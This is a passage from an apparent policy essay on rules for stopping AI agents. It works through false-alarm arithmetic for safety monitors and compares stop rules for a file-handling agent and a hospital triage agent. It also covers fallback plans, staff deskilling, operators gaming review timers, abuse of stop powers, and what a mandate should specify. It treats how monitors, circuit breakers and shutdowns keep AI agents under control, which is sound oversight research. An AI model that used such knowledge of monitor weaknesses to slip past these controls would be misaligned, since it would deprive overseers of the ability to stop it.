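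For the two higher classes, the paper proposes acting when an incident's damage is about as large as the response's would be. This threshold makes sense if the alarm is certainly real. If the alarm may be false, the incident has to be much more damaging than the stop to justify stopping. The paper leaves detection and verification to later work.

### How many false alarms are worth accepting?

Suppose a monitor checks an agent every hour. In one hour out of 1,000, the agent is about to cause serious harm. The monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those hours, but also in 1% of safe hours. Over 100,000 hours:

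- 100 hours are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 hours are safe, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 999 of them.
- 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 8.7%.

More than nine alarms in ten are false, although the monitor sounds accurate. Stopping can still be right. On average, it pays when

share of alarms that are real × harm a stop prevents > cost of a stop

With these figures, the harm prevented must be more than about 11.5 times the loss caused by a stop (1,094 ÷ 95). If half the harm has already happened when the agent stops, the total harm must be more than 23 times that loss.

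| Dangerous hours | False alarms in safe hours | Share of alarms that are real | Harm prevented must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8.7% | 11.5 times the cost |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 48.7% | 2.1 times the cost |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 49.0% | 2.0 times the cost |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% | 106 times the cost |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more dangers. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% only lowers the first multiple from 11.5 to 11.1.

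Critics of a mandate can fairly object that recovery margins are hard to measure and that existing monitors are unreliable. SafetyDrift, Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. If its error rates held where only one run in 1,000 was dangerous, stopping at every alarm would be worthwhile only if the harm prevented by a correct stop exceeded about 125 times the harm caused by a stop. This is a good objection to shutting down a hospital system whenever such a monitor raises an alarm, but it matters much less when stopping an agent would do little harm.

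### An office assistant and a hospital agent

Suppose each stop of the file agent costs $200 in delayed work, and stopping on a real alarm saves a $20,000 contract. The harm is 100 times the cost of a stop, well above the 11.5 times needed to justify stopping. Over 100,000 hours, the stops cost $218,800 and prevent $1.9 million in losses. If the agent had only misfiled documents, and sorting them out cost $1,000, the harm would be only five times the cost of a stop, and stopping would not be worthwhile. But people can correct misfiling later, so a rule about exhausted margins would not apply to it.

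Suddenly losing an AI office assistant is disruptive, but usually bearable. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, the output of Italian users of the code-sharing platform GitHub fell by around 50% in the first two business days, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). That is about one lost day of work. A revised analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that the effect shrank over the following days.

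Researchers disagree about who lost the most from the ban. The revised analysis suggests that AI can make less experienced programmers less productive on complex tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, found that the ban cut novices' productivity by 15.2% but didn't significantly change that of more experienced users. The novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. All these figures concern a chatbot, and a company that has handed whole tasks to agents may lose more.

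Now suppose an agent ranks a hospital's emergency patients. If it kept running during a dangerous hour, it would seriously harm two patients. When it stops without warning, nurses have to rank everyone by hand, and the delay seriously harms one patient for every two stops. Stopping in a dangerous hour therefore prevents only four times as much harm as it causes. Over 100,000 hours, automatic stops would protect 190 patients and harm 547.

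If the nurses had a paper system that they practised regularly, the stops might harm only one patient in every 20. The multiple would then be 40, and the stops would harm about 55 patients while still protecting 190. Even without the paper system, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would mean that the stops protected more patients than they harmed, 190 compared with 97. These figures are invented, but they show how the same rule can be right for one agent and dangerous for another.

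### Keeping services running after a stop

An outage in July 2024, caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, suggests how much a sudden stop could disrupt hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports that researchers detected disruptions at 759 US hospitals. The disruptions affected nearly 1,100 services, of which 631 were non-clinical or impossible to categorise. These figures do not show how many patients were harmed.

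When a cyberattack forces a hospital onto its backup procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs $10 million, or roughly $400,000 a day, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. If only 8.7% of alarms were real, stopping for a day at that price after every alarm would be worthwhile only if each stop for a real alarm prevented nearly $5 million of harm on average. A planned stop should cost less because the hospital would have no attack damage to repair.

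These costs are a reason to require a fallback before an agent goes into service. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes forbidding companies from creating a dependency that prevents a safe shutdown. On that principle, a hospital that cannot safely switch off its agent should not have introduced it in that form.

The quickest fallback is often a less capable model. When the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the company kept all its other models available, so customers could switch. But switching helps only if the fault lies in the model. If a forged invoice would also fool the less capable model, or someone has stolen the agent's access token, switching won't remove the danger. A less capable model may also make more mistakes, so the operator should test it on the task in advance and give it fewer permissions.

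People can take over only if they still have the skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. They found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop, and the review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way.

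A mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) suggests that a society that has fully handed a skill over to AI may be unable to recover it, but that modest compulsory practice preserves a surprising amount of the skill. The first result depends on the assumption that people with almost no skill relearn extremely slowly. A single hospital could avoid the problem by hiring staff trained elsewhere, but a whole profession could not. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recommends training ultrasound staff to work without AI, though it acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that they have lost skills. Regular shutdown drills would give staff this practice and also test the kill switch.

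A fallback can provide less than the normal service. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum during an AI interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. The US continuity rules Perez examined cover emergencies and recovery, but none requires an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI. The authority that orders stops would also need its own fallback plan, in case it relies on the system it wants to stop. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) gives other organisations similar advice.

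Good fallbacks also make people more likely to use a stop. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more willing to authorise drastic measures if they know the side effects will be manageable. The same applies, on a smaller scale, to a hospital manager deciding whether to switch off an agent.

### Manipulation, competitors and abuse

A fixed limit gives operators a reason to manipulate the measurement. If the file agent must stop when a deletion has gone ten minutes without review, an employee can click "reviewed" without looking. A company could also label a risky action reversible, or use the undo window its supplier advertises instead of the time staff need to restore a file.

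Surprise tests make it harder for a company to understate its response time. An inspector could have a harmless test file deleted and time how long staff take to notice and restore it. If the company claims 15 minutes and the test takes 40, the company has to use 40. Some ways of avoiding stops would be welcome. A company that extends its undo window from 30 minutes to 48 hours will have fewer emergency stops, and its customers will be safer.

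Competitors may keep running their agents through similar alarms. In the example, an operator that halts its agent for an hour at each alarm loses about 1.1% of its running time. A rule that covers every operator in a country removes even this small disadvantage among domestic companies, though foreign companies could still gain an advantage.

The power to stop AI can also be abused. A government could use it against a company it dislikes, and a cloud provider could cut off a competitor's agent and call it a safety measure. Public fear may also make officials too quick to act. Frazier and Klaassen cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development.

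A measured trigger gives officials less freedom than a general power to stop dangerous systems, because they would have to identify the harm, estimate when it would become irreversible, and explain why a narrower measure would not prevent it. The government's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 included none of these details. Officials may need to keep some evidence secret, but an independent judge or reviewer could still see it. Anyone who orders a stop in bad faith should have to pay for the losses it causes.

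### Comparing the four rules

Suppose a person checks each alarm before any stop, confirming nine in ten of the real ones and dismissing nine in ten of the false ones. Stops fall from 1,094 to about 185, but the person wrongly dismisses nine or ten real dangers. The table uses these figures for an operator's duty to stop and the earlier figures for an automatic stop.

| Rule | File agent | Hospital agent |
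|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop at a fixed limit | Saves about $1.68 million after the cost of stops | Harms 357 more patients than it protects without a fallback, but protects 135 more than it harms with one |
| Duty on the operator to stop | Saves about $1.67 million, before paying anyone to check | Protects 78 more patients than it harms without a fallback, and 162 more with one, if staff have time to check |
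| Graded restriction ending in a stop | Blocks deletions first, so the agent can keep sorting files | Nurses approve each ranking while someone checks the alarm |
| Case-by-case judgement | Depends on whether someone on duty chooses to act | Also depends on the staff, but lets them allow for unusual circumstances |

Checking alarms before stopping the file agent adds nothing because a stop disrupts so little. An automatic stop is the better rule, and it works at night when nobody is watching. If the agent has useful work that deletes nothing, blocking only its deletions would disrupt even less.

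In the hospital, checking the alarm before stopping the agent prevents many harmful stops, but a 15-minute check is too slow if a bad ranking harms someone within ten minutes. Under graded restriction, nurses approve each ranking from the moment the alarm sounds, so the agent cannot act alone during the check. If they confirm the fault or cannot keep up with the approvals, they stop the agent and switch to paper.

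The operator should also have a duty to act if the software fails, whichever of these rules applies. Case-by-case judgement is too weak a rule for either the software or the operator, because it lets people postpone the decision until the margin is gone. It is better suited to withdrawing a model worldwide or shutting down a network, where the side effects are large and hard to predict. Even then, the law should settle in advance who decides and how quickly.

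### What a workable mandate must specify

A workable mandate would require operators to block an agent's irreversible actions before the recovery margin runs out, and to shut the agent down only if blocking them is not enough. The table shows how this mandate might apply to the two agents.

| Part of the rule | File agent | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Deleting files | Changing the order in which patients are seen |
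| Measurement | Ten minutes without a review | The slowest time staff need in drills to correct a ranking |
| Safe state | No deletions pending, and staff can open every file | Nurses rank patients on paper |
| Exceptions | None | A few minutes of supervised use while nurses take over |
| Independent review | Occasional surprise tests | An outside review after every full stop |
| Restart | The repair works on copies of the files | The agent's rankings match the nurses' in a trial before staff rely on them |

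Whether the rule applies should depend on what an agent can do, not on the size of its model. A small model with access to a bank account needs an emergency limit, while an agent that can only read public web pages does not. The rule should cover a developer's tests if the agents could reach other people's systems. It must also name who operates each control, since Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

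Margin measurements should come from drills and use slow response times. If nobody can estimate how much margin remains for an irreversible action, the operator should treat the margin as zero and require approval before the agent acts. A public body could standardise the tests. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that McEachran describes, would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents.

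The operator should define the safe state before the agent starts work, including what happens to unfinished tasks and who takes over. Gruetzemacher recommends that a system disconnect if its circuit breaker fails. Disconnecting the hospital agent is safe only if nurses can take over at once, so the paper system has to be ready whenever the agent is running.

Exceptions should cover only cases where stopping would cause serious harm, and lost revenue should not qualify. Each exception needs a time limit, a named approver, and restrictions on the agent in the meantime. Otherwise a hospital could keep using a faulty agent for months because it had put off training its nurses.

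Independent reviewers should see false alarms and near misses as well as successful stops. If a monitor raises too many false alarms, they can require the company to improve it before frustrated staff switch it off. Perez proposes that when an operator presents credible evidence, the authorities should have to give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 with up to five independent organisations that assess AI models. Participation is voluntary, however, and mandatory stopping would need reviewers with a right of access.

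Before a restart, the operator should find the cause, test the repair and deal with any unfinished actions. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people verify that the threat is gone. After a brief false alarm, the file agent's operator could approve the restart alone. After serious harm, someone independent should decide, and by a set deadline should either approve the restart or explain what the operator still has to fix.
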